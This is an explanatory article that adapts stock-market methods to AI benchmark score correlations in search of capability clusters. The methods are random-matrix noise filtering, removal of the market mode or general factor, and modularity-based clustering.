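# Filtering the general factor and random noise out of AI benchmark correlations to find clusters of capabilities

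## Benchmark scores as a correlation matrix

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score an AI model, usually by the percentage it gets right. Benchmarks are designed to test different things, such as school mathematics, software repair, graduate-level science and image understanding, but their scores are positively correlated. A language model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at programming too.

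Similarly, most stocks move in the same direction on most days. Around 2000, physicists working on financial data began to discard the part of the correlations that chance alone would produce, subtract the movement shared by the whole market, and look for groups of stocks in what remained. The same procedure, applied to benchmark scores, should reveal any capability clusters that exist. A capability cluster is a set of benchmarks that stay correlated after the removal of whatever raises all scores at once, because they draw on a shared ability.

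The interest in such clusters is partly practical. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers care about whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it scores on any particular mathematics benchmark. This assumes that ability at mathematics is distinct from being a good model in general. A large table of scores is one place to look for such an ability.

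### From scores to correlations

The table has one row per model and one column per benchmark. The left half of the example below gives invented scores for five models on three benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Images | Maths, standardised | Coding, standardised | Images, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 55 | 20 | −1.41 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 35 | −0.71 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
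| C | 40 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 65 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| E | 60 | 65 | 50 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0 |

Coding scores run only from 50 to 70 and image scores from 20 to 80, so a 5-point lead in coding is as large, relative to the spread of scores, as a 15-point lead in images. Standardising removes this difference in scale by subtracting the column's mean from each score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread (here 14.1, 7.1 and 21.2). Every column in the right half then has a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1.

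The correlation between two benchmarks is then the average, over all models, of the product of their standardised scores. For maths and coding the five products are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.8. Models that are above the mean on both benchmarks, or below it on both, push the correlation up towards its maximum of 1, and models that are good at one and bad at the other push it down towards −1. The same sum for the other two pairs gives 0.6 each time. Written out as a table, these numbers are the correlation matrix:

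| | Maths | Coding | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Images | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

With N benchmarks, the matrix has N rows and N columns, regardless of how many models were tested. Reordering the models doesn't change the matrix.

### Components and eigenvalues

A component is a weighted sum of the standardised benchmarks. The first component uses the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible from model to model, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Without this condition, the variance could be increased indefinitely by using larger weights. In the example, the weights are 0.60 for maths, 0.60 for coding and 0.54 for images, which give models A to E the values −2.02, −1.65, 0.76, 1.65 and 1.27. The variance of these five values, 2.34, is the component's eigenvalue. Each of the three standardised benchmarks has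 a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3, and the first component accounts for 78% of it.

The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks.

| Component | Maths weight | Coding weight | Images weight | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 2.34 | 78% |
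| Second | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.84 | 0.46 | 15% |
| Third | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.20 | 7% |

Each component's weights are an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, so in practice nobody searches for them by trial. Multiplying the matrix by these weights gives the same weights times the eigenvalue. For maths in the first component, 1 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.54 comes to 1.40, which is the eigenvalue, 2.34, times the maths weight, 0.60.

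The three eigenvalues would each be 1 if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, and would be 3, 0 and 0 if the benchmarks ranked and spaced the models identically. Real score tables can come close to the second case. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzed 19 models with complete scores on five well-known tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, and found eigenvalues of 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, with almost equal weights on all five benchmarks.

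All the weights of the first component in the example are positive, and this could not have come out otherwise. The variance of a sum with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ is

w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + 2(0.8·w₁w₂ + 0.6·w₁w₃ + 0.6·w₂w₃).

When every correlation in a matrix is positive, the weights in the sum with the largest variance all have the same sign. If one of the three weights were negative and the other two positive, its products with the other two would be negative and would reduce the variance. Making that weight positive would leave the squares unchanged, and those products would then add to the variance. For example, changing the images weight from 0.54 to −0.54 cuts the variance from 2.34 to 0.80. The weights could all be negative, but that is the same component with its signs reversed. This result is a case of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which *Spectral methods and cluster structure in correlation-based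 networks* (2007) applies to the correlations between stocks.

When all the correlations are positive, the first component always has weights of one sign, so finding such a component adds no evidence for a general ability beyond the correlations themselves. Every later component must have weights of both signs, because otherwise it would be correlated with the first. The second component will therefore always look like a trade-off between two groups of benchmarks, even when no model has become worse at one group by becoming better at the other.

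The first component is computed from the data, whereas the general factor, a supposed single ability that raises scores on all benchmarks, is a hypothesis about why the data look that way. Psychologists have argued over this difference since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on diverse mental tests all correlate positively and proposed a "general intelligence" to explain the pattern. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity, which is well established, from the causal entity. Critics have denied that entity since at least 1916, arguing that tests drawing on overlapping sets of many small abilities would correlate in the same way. In finance, *EWMA Principal Eigenportfolios of Equity Returns* (2026) is cautious in a milder way, treating broad participation of stocks in the leading component as support for reading it as "the market", but not as proof of one particular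 cause.

### How strongly real benchmarks correlate

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of benchmark results and has computed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks in a subset of it. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch kept only benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common. That left 15 benchmarks (the summary of the analysis gives 17). Epoch used rank correlations, which replace each score with the model's place in the ranking, because scores bunch up near a benchmark's ceiling and the relation between two benchmarks then stops being a straight line.

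The median correlation over all pairs was 0.73. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. One sentence in the description of the method swaps these two figures, but Epoch AI's newsletter also gives them as they are here.

Epoch AI reads the small difference of 0.11 between same-category and cross-category correlations as a sign of how much benchmarks agree across subjects. The same difference can also mean that benchmarks within a category are moderately correlated once a general factor is removed. Suppose that this factor affects all benchmarks equally and fully accounts for the 0.68 correlation between benchmarks from different categories. It then leaves 0.32 of each benchmark's variance unexplained. The additional 0.11 shared by two benchmarks from the same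 category gives a correlation of about 0.34 (0.11/0.32) between their remainders. This figure is only a rough illustration, because the inputs are medians of rank correlations, some of them from a handful of models. Still, it shows why filtering is useful, since a strong general factor can hide groups that are visible without it.

These medians are old. The newest model mentioned in Epoch AI's analysis is Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and the page still showed the same medians in early December 2026. By then, the data behind Epoch AI's summary index had grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

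Other tables show similar agreement between benchmarks. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) covers 61 models and 24 benchmarks and reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.52, which it calls modest at best. Kendall's tau is usually lower than the rank correlation that Epoch AI used. A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put about 76% of all pairs of models in the same order, and for normally distributed scores it corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.71. Epoch AI found nearly the same degree of agreement but described it as high. Krakauer found positive correlations for all 28 pairs of eight older benchmarks, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 with a mean of 0.82.

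Part of this agreement comes from the choice of models. A model from 2019 will score lower than a model from 2025 on almost any test, so benchmarks whose results span many years will correlate highly with each other. Epoch AI gives the example of METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI models can complete and has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and over such a short period two benchmarks can differ more in how they rank models. A correlation between benchmarks therefore depends on the model population, the set of models whose scores were used to calculate it.

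Because benchmark scores are so highly correlated, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one "general capability" scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that could produce this single dimension. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, each needing its own work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

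### The correspondence with stocks

*Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (Bouchaud and Potters, 2009) sets out the financial method for any N quantities observed T times. For stocks, T is the number of trading days. The paper also gives a biological example, in which the quantities include blood pressure and cholesterol and T is the size of the population. AI benchmark scores fit the same description, with N benchmarks and T models.

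| Stock market | AI benchmarks |
|---|---|
| N stocks | N benchmarks |
| T trading days | T models |
| A stock's return (relative price change) on one day | A model's score on one benchmark |
| The market, which moves all stocks | The general factor, which would raise all scores |
| Industry sectors | Capability clusters |

Components also have a counterpart in finance, the portfolio. The weights give the amount of each stock to buy or, where they are negative, to sell short, and the eigenvalue is the variance of the portfolio's returns. Bouchaud and Potters give the example of buying Coca-Cola and selling Pepsi. The two shares move so closely together that the portfolio's value hardly changes, so its eigenvalue is small. The third component in the invented table, maths minus coding, has a small eigenvalue for the same reason. The portfolio with the largest eigenvalue holds roughly equal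 amounts of every stock, and financial physicists call it the market mode.

*A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* (Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, 2001) found that most eigenvalues of a stock correlation matrix lie within the range that the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts for purely random data. The largest eigenvalue reflected an influence common to all stocks, and others outside the range corresponded to groups of stocks that matched familiar business sectors. However, *Community detection for correlation matrices* (MacMahon and Garlaschelli, 2014) removed both the noise and the market-wide movement and found groups that only partly overlap with industries. Stock groups can be compared with a published list of industries, whereas the analysis of AI models is supposed to find the list of abilities.

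The comparison with stock returns is weakest in the rows. Returns are changes in price, and over short periods they have almost no trend. Benchmark scores are levels that rise from one generation of models to the next, so a table of scores covering several years is more like a table of prices. Any two stocks that rose for a decade have correlated prices, even if their businesses are unrelated. Models also descend from one another and train on overlapping text. Krakauer stresses that they are not independent draws from a population, because each developer builds its next model to improve on the last, with the known benchmarks in mind.

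The question is whether the correlations between benchmarks still have any structure after the general factor and random noise are removed, and if so, whether that structure reflects different abilities. Models with similar overall scores can differ by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. One pair of models isn't enough to tell whether software engineering is a separate ability or one company just worked harder on it.

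Benchmarks can also cluster for reasons other than a shared capability. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data is often a stand-in for model size. When the informal analysis *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* filled the gaps in Epoch AI's table with average scores, the benchmarks grouped by release date, because release date determined which models had been tested on them. In the invented table, the second component separates images from maths and coding. This could reflect a visual ability, but it could also reflect the peculiarities of model C, which alone accounts for 62% of that component's variance.

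## How finance separates signal from chance in a correlation matrix

A single unusual model like model C would matter less if the invented table had more models, but chance produces components in large tables too. Physicists who study stock returns therefore start by calculating how large an eigenvalue chance alone can produce.

### Correlations between unrelated series

If two stocks have a true correlation of 0, their measured correlation over T trading days will still differ slightly from 0 by chance. Its typical size is 1/√T, or 0.02 for 2,500 days (about ten years of trading).

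The correlation matrix of two stocks with correlation c has eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c. A chance correlation of 0.02 therefore moves the eigenvalues only slightly, from 1 to 1.02 and 0.98. With hundreds of stocks, the errors add up. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always average 1, and their variance equals the sum of the squared off-diagonal correlations divided by N. For unrelated stocks, each of the N(N − 1) off-diagonal correlations has an average square of about 1/T, so the variance of the eigenvalues is about N/T, which is the ratio q. For 445 stocks and 2,500 days, q is 0.178 and the eigenvalues have a standard deviation of about 0.42, roughly twenty times the typical error of 0.02 in a single correlation.

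*Cleaning large Correlation Matrices* (Bun, Bouchaud and Potters, 2016) points out that the eigenvalues stay distorted even with a longer record if the number of stocks grows in proportion to its length.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

The mathematicians Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur derived the whole distribution of these chance eigenvalues in 1967. Take a table of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and let N and T grow while q stays fixed. The density of eigenvalues at the value λ is then

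ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πqσ²λ)

between the two edges

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √q)²,

and no eigenvalues lie outside them. Standardised data have σ² = 1. The upper edge, λ₊, is the noise edge, the largest eigenvalue that chance alone is expected to produce. It depends only on q:

| q | Observations per series (T/N) | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
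| 0.1 | 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Even with four times as many days as stocks, the largest eigenvalue produced by chance is nine times the smallest. If the number of series, N, exceeds the number of observations, T, at least N − T of the eigenvalues are exactly 0, because T observations can't vary in more than T directions. The formula describes the remaining eigenvalues.

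The law assumes that the numbers are independent, both from day to day and from stock to stock, and that their variance is finite. They don't have to follow a bell curve, which matters because stock returns contain far more extreme days than a bell curve would produce. The sharp upper edge also requires that extreme values not be too common (technically, that the fourth moment be finite). Otherwise, a single extreme value can create a large eigenvalue by itself.

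Dependence between days widens the range of chance eigenvalues. Bun and colleagues tested a method for correcting eigenvalues on Japanese stocks. It matched later data best when they set q 20% above its actual value, as if a sixth of the trading days were missing. They attribute this to weak correlations between a stock's returns on successive days. For European stocks, the best adjustment was 10%.

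### The eigenvalues of real stock returns

In a typical case, MacMahon and Garlaschelli analyzed 445 stocks from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, over 2,500 days between 2001 and 2011. The square root of q is 0.42, so under the law, chance alone would produce eigenvalues between 0.33 and 2.02. The largest observed eigenvalue was about 175, and only a handful of others exceeded 2.02. As a check, they randomly shuffled the order of each stock's returns separately, which keeps each stock's distribution of returns but destroys the correlations between stocks. The eigenvalues of the shuffled data agreed with the law.

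Two groups of physicists first published such comparisons in 1999. *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices* (Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues, 1999) used the daily price changes of 406 S&P 500 stocks over 1,309 days. The noise edge was 2.42, and the largest eigenvalue was 25 times as high. *Universal and non-universal properties of cross-correlations in financial time series* (Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, 1999) used half-hourly price changes of the 1,000 largest US stocks, with 6,448 observations each. The noise edge was 1.94, and the largest eigenvalue was about 50. In both studies, most eigenvalues fell where the law predicted.

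A matching distribution doesn't prove that these eigenvalues contain only noise, so both groups also looked at the eigenvectors. If a component is pure chance, its weights should follow a bell curve centred on 0, with no stock or group of stocks standing out. The weights fit this curve for components inside the noise range but clearly departed from it for the largest ones.

Plerou and colleagues added a test from nuclear physics, where random matrices describe the energy levels of heavy nuclei. Neighbouring eigenvalues of a random matrix are rarely very close together. They fitted a curve to the gaps between their eigenvalues, with a parameter that is 1 for such matrices and 0 for eigenvalues scattered independently, and obtained 0.99. This result can't rule out real structure inside the noise range, because the pattern of gaps is nearly the same for a wide range of random matrices, including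 ones computed from data with real correlations.

The smallest eigenvalues also deviated from the law. Some were about 0.25, below the lower edge of 0.37, and only a few companies had large weights in the corresponding components. According to the 1999 paper, this meant that these companies were uncorrelated with each other. But in their longer study of the same data, Plerou and colleagues found that the component with the smallest eigenvalue was the difference between the stocks of Texas Instruments and Micron Technology, as in the Coca-Cola and Pepsi example. The correlation between these two chipmakers, 0.64, was the highest in the sample. An eigenvalue below the lower edge can therefore indicate a pair of near-duplicates, but the usual filter treats everything below the upper edge as noise.

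### Correcting the noise variance

A noise edge of 2.02 is too high for the S&P 500 data, because it is calculated for noise with a variance of 1. The eigenvalues must add up to N, so a large first eigenvalue leaves less for the others. In MacMahon and Garlaschelli's data, the first eigenvalue is 175 out of a total of 445, and the other 444 average only 0.61.

Laloux and colleagues corrected for this by lowering the noise variance to

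σ² = 1 − λ₁/N,

where λ₁ is the largest observed eigenvalue. In their data this gives 1 − 61/406, or 0.85, and lowers the noise edge from 2.42 to 2.06. (The caption of one of their figures puts the largest eigenvalue at 30 times the original edge instead of 25, but only 25 is consistent with 0.85.) Several more eigenvalues still lay above the corrected edge, and if these are real, they too take variance away from the noise. The authors therefore varied σ² until the law fitted the observed distribution best, which happened at 0.74. The noise edge was then 1.79. About 94% of the eigenvalues fitted the law, and the other 6%, or about 24 components, carried 26% of the variance.

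For the 445 stocks, the correction lowers the noise edge from 2.02 to 1.23. MacMahon and Garlaschelli used the uncorrected value, so a component with an eigenvalue of 1.5 would count as noise in their analysis but as signal after the correction. The correction matters more when the first component is larger, and the first component of benchmark scores can be much larger than that of stocks.

The correction is only approximate because it subtracts the same amount of variance from every stock, although some stocks follow the market more closely than others. The remaining variance therefore differs between stocks, which spreads the chance eigenvalues more widely than the law predicts with a single σ². Fitting σ² to the data is also partly circular, because it picks the value that makes most of the eigenvalues look like noise.

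### Components too weak to detect

An eigenvalue inside the noise range can still belong to a real component. Suppose that unlimited data would show one component with an eigenvalue of μ, greater than 1, and that all the other eigenvalues would be 1 (or so close to it that the difference doesn't matter). The mathematicians Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché worked out what happens to this component in a limited sample. For large N and T, the largest observed eigenvalue is

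λ = μ + qμ/(μ − 1) if μ is greater than 1 + √q,

λ = (1 + √q)² if μ is smaller.

If a component's true eigenvalue is below the threshold of 1 + √q, the largest observed eigenvalue sits at the noise edge, where it would be without the component. Above the threshold, the component's observed eigenvalue rises past the noise edge, but it is larger than the true eigenvalue.

The estimated weights are also wrong. Their agreement with the true weights can be expressed as a squared overlap, which is 1 if the two sets of weights are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Above the threshold, Bun and colleagues give it as

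(μ/λ) × (1 − q/(μ − 1)²).

For the 445 stocks and 2,500 days, with a noise variance of 1, the threshold is 1.42 and the formulas give these values:

| True eigenvalue | Observed eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.02 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.03 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3.27 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10.20 | 0.98 |

A component just above the threshold is real, but noise mostly determines which stocks have the largest weights in it. Plerou and colleagues found a similar pattern over time. When they recomputed the eigenvectors for later periods, the first had an overlap (not squared) of about 0.85 with its counterpart a year later, and the overlaps were smaller for eigenvalues closer to the noise edge. Estimation error would produce this decline, but real changes in how companies are related could also contribute.

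The threshold also limits how small or weakly correlated a group of stocks can be and still be detected. If k stocks all have a correlation of r with each other and none with the rest, their common component has a true eigenvalue of 1 + (k − 1)r. The group is detectable only if (k − 1)r exceeds √q, which is 0.42 in this example. When r is 0.1, six stocks give 0.5, which is just enough, but five give 0.4 and can't be distinguished from noise.

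Someone who already suspected that these five stocks belonged together could still confirm it easily, because each of their ten correlations is about five times its typical error of 0.02. The threshold applies to a search through the eigenvalues with no prior idea of which stocks form a group.

### Ways of cleaning the matrix

Investors care about these errors because standard portfolio theory, which Harry Markowitz founded in 1952, uses the correlation matrix to find the portfolio with the least variance for a given expected return. The calculation favours components with small eigenvalues because they look safest, but Laloux and colleagues warned that noise affects these components most. Bun and colleagues show that, for a wide class of data, the variance of the resulting portfolio is 1/(1 − q) times the lowest achievable variance. With twice as many days as stocks, q is 1/2 and the variance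 is double the lowest achievable.

Clipping, the simplest remedy, keeps every eigenvalue above the noise edge and replaces the rest with their average, so that the total stays at N. It then rebuilds the matrix from the new eigenvalues and the old eigenvectors. Plerou and colleagues tested a similar method by using correlations from 1994 to build portfolios for 1995. They chose the portfolios using the actual returns of 1995, which ruled out errors in forecasting returns. With the unfiltered correlations, the variance in 1995 was 170% higher than predicted. When they kept only the 13 largest components and reset the diagonal of the matrix to 1, the gap fell to 25%. The filtered matrix predicted risk much better, but the portfolios were not necessarily less risky.

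Linear shrinkage needs no noise edge. It mixes the observed matrix with the identity matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else:

cleaned matrix = α × observed matrix + (1 − α) × identity matrix.

Each eigenvalue λ becomes 1 + α(λ − 1), which moves the eigenvalues toward 1. The statisticians Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf showed in 2004 how to estimate the best α from the data when N is large. Their formula compares the observed matrix's distance from the identity matrix with the distance that sampling error would produce, and gives an α of 0 if sampling error accounts for the whole distance.

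Linear shrinkage is useful for estimating risk but not for finding groups. It multiplies every correlation between two different stocks by the same α, so the ranking of pairs by correlation stays the same. Clipping changes the pattern of correlations because it removes the contribution of some components and keeps that of others.

The third family consists of rotationally invariant estimators, which keep the observed eigenvectors and look for the best eigenvalue to attach to each. (Linear shrinkage and clipping technically belong to this family too, but their eigenvalues usually aren't the best ones.) The best value is the true variance of the portfolio whose weights are the observed eigenvector. Calculating it directly would require the true correlation matrix. For large N, however, a formula using only the observed eigenvalues comes close:

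cleaned eigenvalue = λ / |1 − q + qλg(λ)|²,

where g(λ) is the average of 1/(λ − λⱼ) over all the observed eigenvalues λⱼ. To avoid dividing by zero, the calculation adds a small imaginary number to λ.

The table shows these differences for the earlier example, in which a single real component with a true eigenvalue of 3 appears in the sample as 3.27. It also includes two eigenvalues from inside the noise range. The α value of 0.5 is only illustrative.

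| Observed eigenvalue | After clipping | After linear shrinkage | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

The best value for the real component is below even its true eigenvalue of 3, because the observed eigenvector points partly in the wrong direction and a portfolio built from it has less variance than one with the correct weights. For very large eigenvalues, the observed value is about q above the true one and the best value is about q below it, so the observed value should be reduced by about 2q, but clipping doesn't correct for either difference.

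Bun and colleagues tested the formula on 500 US stocks. They cleaned the correlations from four years of returns and compared the cleaned eigenvalues with the variance of the corresponding portfolios over the next three months. The two agreed closely on average. Clipping did well for intermediate eigenvalues but set the large ones too high. In simulations, the formula removed more than 98% of the squared error in the eigenvalues even with 100 series, the smallest number they tried. None of these methods corrects the eigenvectors, so any wrong weights in a component remain after cleaning.

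Researchers still often use clipping and similar filters before grouping stocks. In *Longitudinal Market Structure Detection Using a Dynamic Modularity-Spectral Algorithm*, Wirth, Medda and Schröder (2024) used the Marchenko-Pastur law to filter noise from S&P 500 correlations before clustering the stocks. Portfolios built from the clusters earned more per unit of risk than an equally weighted market portfolio. The procedure also included new clustering and stock-selection steps, so this comparison doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

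### Small matrices

With hundreds of stocks, the noise edge is nearly a sharp line. In smaller matrices it blurs, and chance also accounts for a larger share of the variance. *Random Matrix Theory* (2024), an online research notebook, raises the question of how much variance the first few components would explain in data with no structure. For 445 unrelated stocks over 2,500 days, the first component would explain about 2/445 of the variance, or less than half a percent. For 20 unrelated series with 100 observations each, the largest eigenvalue is also about 2, but this is 10% of the total.

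The Tracy-Widom distribution, named after the mathematicians Craig Tracy and Harold Widom, describes how far the largest chance eigenvalue strays from the noise edge. When the noise variance is 1, this eigenvalue is approximately

λ₊ + √q × λ₊^(2/3) × N^(−2/3) × u,

where u is a random number from that distribution. It averages −1.2 and stays below 0.98 in 95% of cases. For the 445 stocks, a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time should therefore use a limit of 2.03, barely above the noise edge of 2.02. For the 20 series, the noise edge is 2.09 and the limit is 2.19. Using the noise edge itself as the limit would give a false alarm in roughly one random table out of six, since u is positive about that often.

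Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, uses simulation instead of a formula. The analyst fills a table of the same size with random numbers, or shuffles each column of the real table separately, and computes the eigenvalues. The analyst repeats this hundreds of times, then compares each real eigenvalue with the random ones of the same rank. Horn kept the components whose eigenvalues exceeded the random average, and later users often require them to exceed 95% of the random values. MacMahon and Garlaschelli apply the same idea on a larger scale when they shuffle returns. Shuffling works for any N and T, and it preserves features of the data that the formulas leave out, such as extreme values or many scores bunched near 100%.

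A strong first component makes ordinary parallel analysis too strict for the components after it. Suppose the first eigenvalue of the 20 series is 12. The other 19 then average 0.42, but the second-largest eigenvalue of a random table is about 1.8. A real second component would need an eigenvalue more than four times that average to pass. Laloux and colleagues corrected this problem by lowering the noise variance. An analyst using parallel analysis can instead simulate tables that contain one strong common factor and compare the real table's second eigenvalue with the simulated ones.

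Shuffling also breaks any connection between the rows of the table. If the real rows resemble one another, the shuffled tables contain more independent observations than the real one, so the estimated noise edge is too low. This error is small for daily stock returns but could be much larger for AI models, many of which are successive versions of the same system.

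## How finance removes the market and finds groups of stocks

Stocks from unrelated industries rise and fall together because news about interest rates or the economy affects nearly every company. This shared movement, called the market mode, is the first component of stock returns. It accounts for 39% of the total variance of 445 stocks in the data that MacMahon and Garlaschelli analyzed. Filtering out noise doesn't remove the market mode, so that step alone doesn't reveal the market's sectors.

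### Why the market hides the groups

In a hypothetical market of 100 stocks, 50 are banks and 50 are oil companies. The correlation is 0.5 between stocks in the same sector and 0.3 between stocks in different sectors. The two sectors are easy to tell apart in a table of these correlations. But a procedure that looks for the grouping with the highest total correlation within groups will put all 100 stocks in one group, because every correlation is positive and each additional pair in a group raises the total.

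MacMahon and Garlaschelli got this result with real data, where all 445 stocks fell into a single group. Other clustering methods can find several groups with the market left in, but they separate the stocks less finely than when it is removed. *Relation between financial market structure and the real economy* (Musmeci, Aste and Di Matteo, 2014) followed 342 New York stocks through overlapping four-year windows between 1997 and 2012. It found between 6 and 19 groups with the market left in, and the largest sometimes contained 240 stocks. With the market removed, it found between 14 and 26.

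### Three parts of the correlation matrix

The usual remedy starts by writing the correlation matrix C as a sum of three matrices:

C = C_random + C_group + C_market.

Each component contributes to the correlation between two stocks. Its contribution is its eigenvalue times the weight of the first stock times the weight of the second. In matrix form this is λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of component i and vᵢ is the column of its weights. The three parts divide the components among themselves:

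- C_market = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ, the contribution of the first component
- C_group = the sum of λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ over all other components above the noise edge
- C_random = the sum of λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ over all components at or below the noise edge

In the invented market, the first component has an eigenvalue of 40.5 and gives every stock a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 40.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.405 to every correlation. The second has an eigenvalue of 10.5, with weights of 0.1 for banks and −0.1 for oil companies. The other 98 eigenvalues are all 0.5 and count as noise.

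| Pair | Market part | Group part | Random part | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sector | 0.405 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.5 |
| Different sectors | 0.405 | −0.105 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A stock with itself | 0.405 | 0.105 | 0.490 | 1 |

The procedure that put all the stocks together now separates the banks from the oil companies, because pairs from different sectors have negative entries, which lower the total. A negative entry means that two stocks are less correlated than the market part alone would make them. The correlation between bank and oil stocks is still 0.3, so they tend to rise and fall together.

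### Two ways to remove the market

One way to remove the market is to delete the first component, as in this example. Marcos López de Prado, who has written textbooks on machine learning in finance, calls this "detoning". The other way is to fit a regression for each stock:

rᵢ(t) = αᵢ + βᵢI(t) + cᵢ(t).

Here rᵢ(t) is the stock's return on day t, I(t) is the return of a market index, αᵢ is a constant, and βᵢ measures how strongly the stock follows the index. The residual, cᵢ(t), is the part of the return that the index doesn't explain. The analyst then computes correlations between the residuals.

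The two ways are closely related. If the returns are standardised and I(t) is the first component, the covariances between the residuals are exactly C − λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ. Choosing between the two ways therefore means choosing which series should represent the market.

In *Emergence of time-horizon invariant correlation structure in financial returns*, Borghesi, Marsili and Miccichè compared ways of removing the market from the returns of 100 large New York stocks in 2002. They measured how much information the groups found in five-minute returns gave about the groups found in unfiltered daily returns. The five-minute groups gave 5% of the information with the market left in and 33% after regression on the S&P 500 index. They gave 91% after deleting the first component, regressing on the average return of the 100 stocks, or subtracting that average. Regression on the S&P 500 had removed only part of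 the market, since most pairs of stocks were still positively correlated afterwards.

For daily returns in New York, every method gave nearly the same groups, and so did the unfiltered data. In London and Paris, however, leaving the market's effect in the data changed the groups at the daily scale too.

After removing the market by regression, an analyst can standardise the residuals and calculate a new correlation matrix with its own noise edge. In the invented market, removing the first component leaves each stock with a variance of 0.595. Standardising again divides the remaining eigenvalues by 0.595, which raises the sector component's eigenvalue from 10.5 to 17.6. *A memory-based method to select the number of relevant components* (2019) follows these steps in a study of stock volatility, because more eigenvalues should then exceed the noise edge and weakly correlated groups should become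 easier to see.

### Modularity for correlation matrices

To find groups in what remains, MacMahon and Garlaschelli adapted a score from network science called modularity. In a network of nodes joined by links, the modularity of a grouping is

Q = (1/2m) × the sum of (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) over all pairs i, j in the same group,

where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between nodes i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of node i's links, and 2m is the sum of these totals. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the baseline, or null model. It approximates how strong the link would be if the network had no groups and each node kept its total.

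Earlier researchers had used correlations as link strengths. For standardised returns, the baseline for stocks i and j is then the product of their correlations with the sum of all returns. Stocks in a large sector correlate strongly with this sum because their own sector makes up much of it, so their baseline is too high.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli illustrate the bias with 1,000 series in eight groups of 4 to 502 members. Series are perfectly correlated within a group and uncorrelated across groups. The largest group is the hardest to detect because the baseline for two of its members is 0.75, which leaves only 0.25 of their correlation of 1. In the smallest group, the baseline is almost 0, so nearly the whole correlation remains.

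They also report that ordinary modularity put all 445 stocks in one group, but this can't be the formula's true maximum. The formula's baseline has the same effect as regressing every stock on the average standardised return, which already removes most of the market. With this baseline, a single group of all the stocks always scores 0, and splitting it in two never lowers the score. In the invented market, ordinary modularity finds the two sectors correctly. The bias from unequal group sizes is a better reason to replace the baseline.

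They propose three baselines that suit correlation matrices:

| What the data would be like without groups | Baseline | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated series of unlimited length | Identity matrix | All correlations between different stocks |
| Unrelated series of limited length | C_random | C_group + C_market |
| Series of limited length that share one common movement | C_random + C_market | C_group |

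The third baseline is used for stocks. With it, a grouping's score is the sum of the group part over all pairs of stocks in the same group, divided by a constant that doesn't affect which grouping scores highest.

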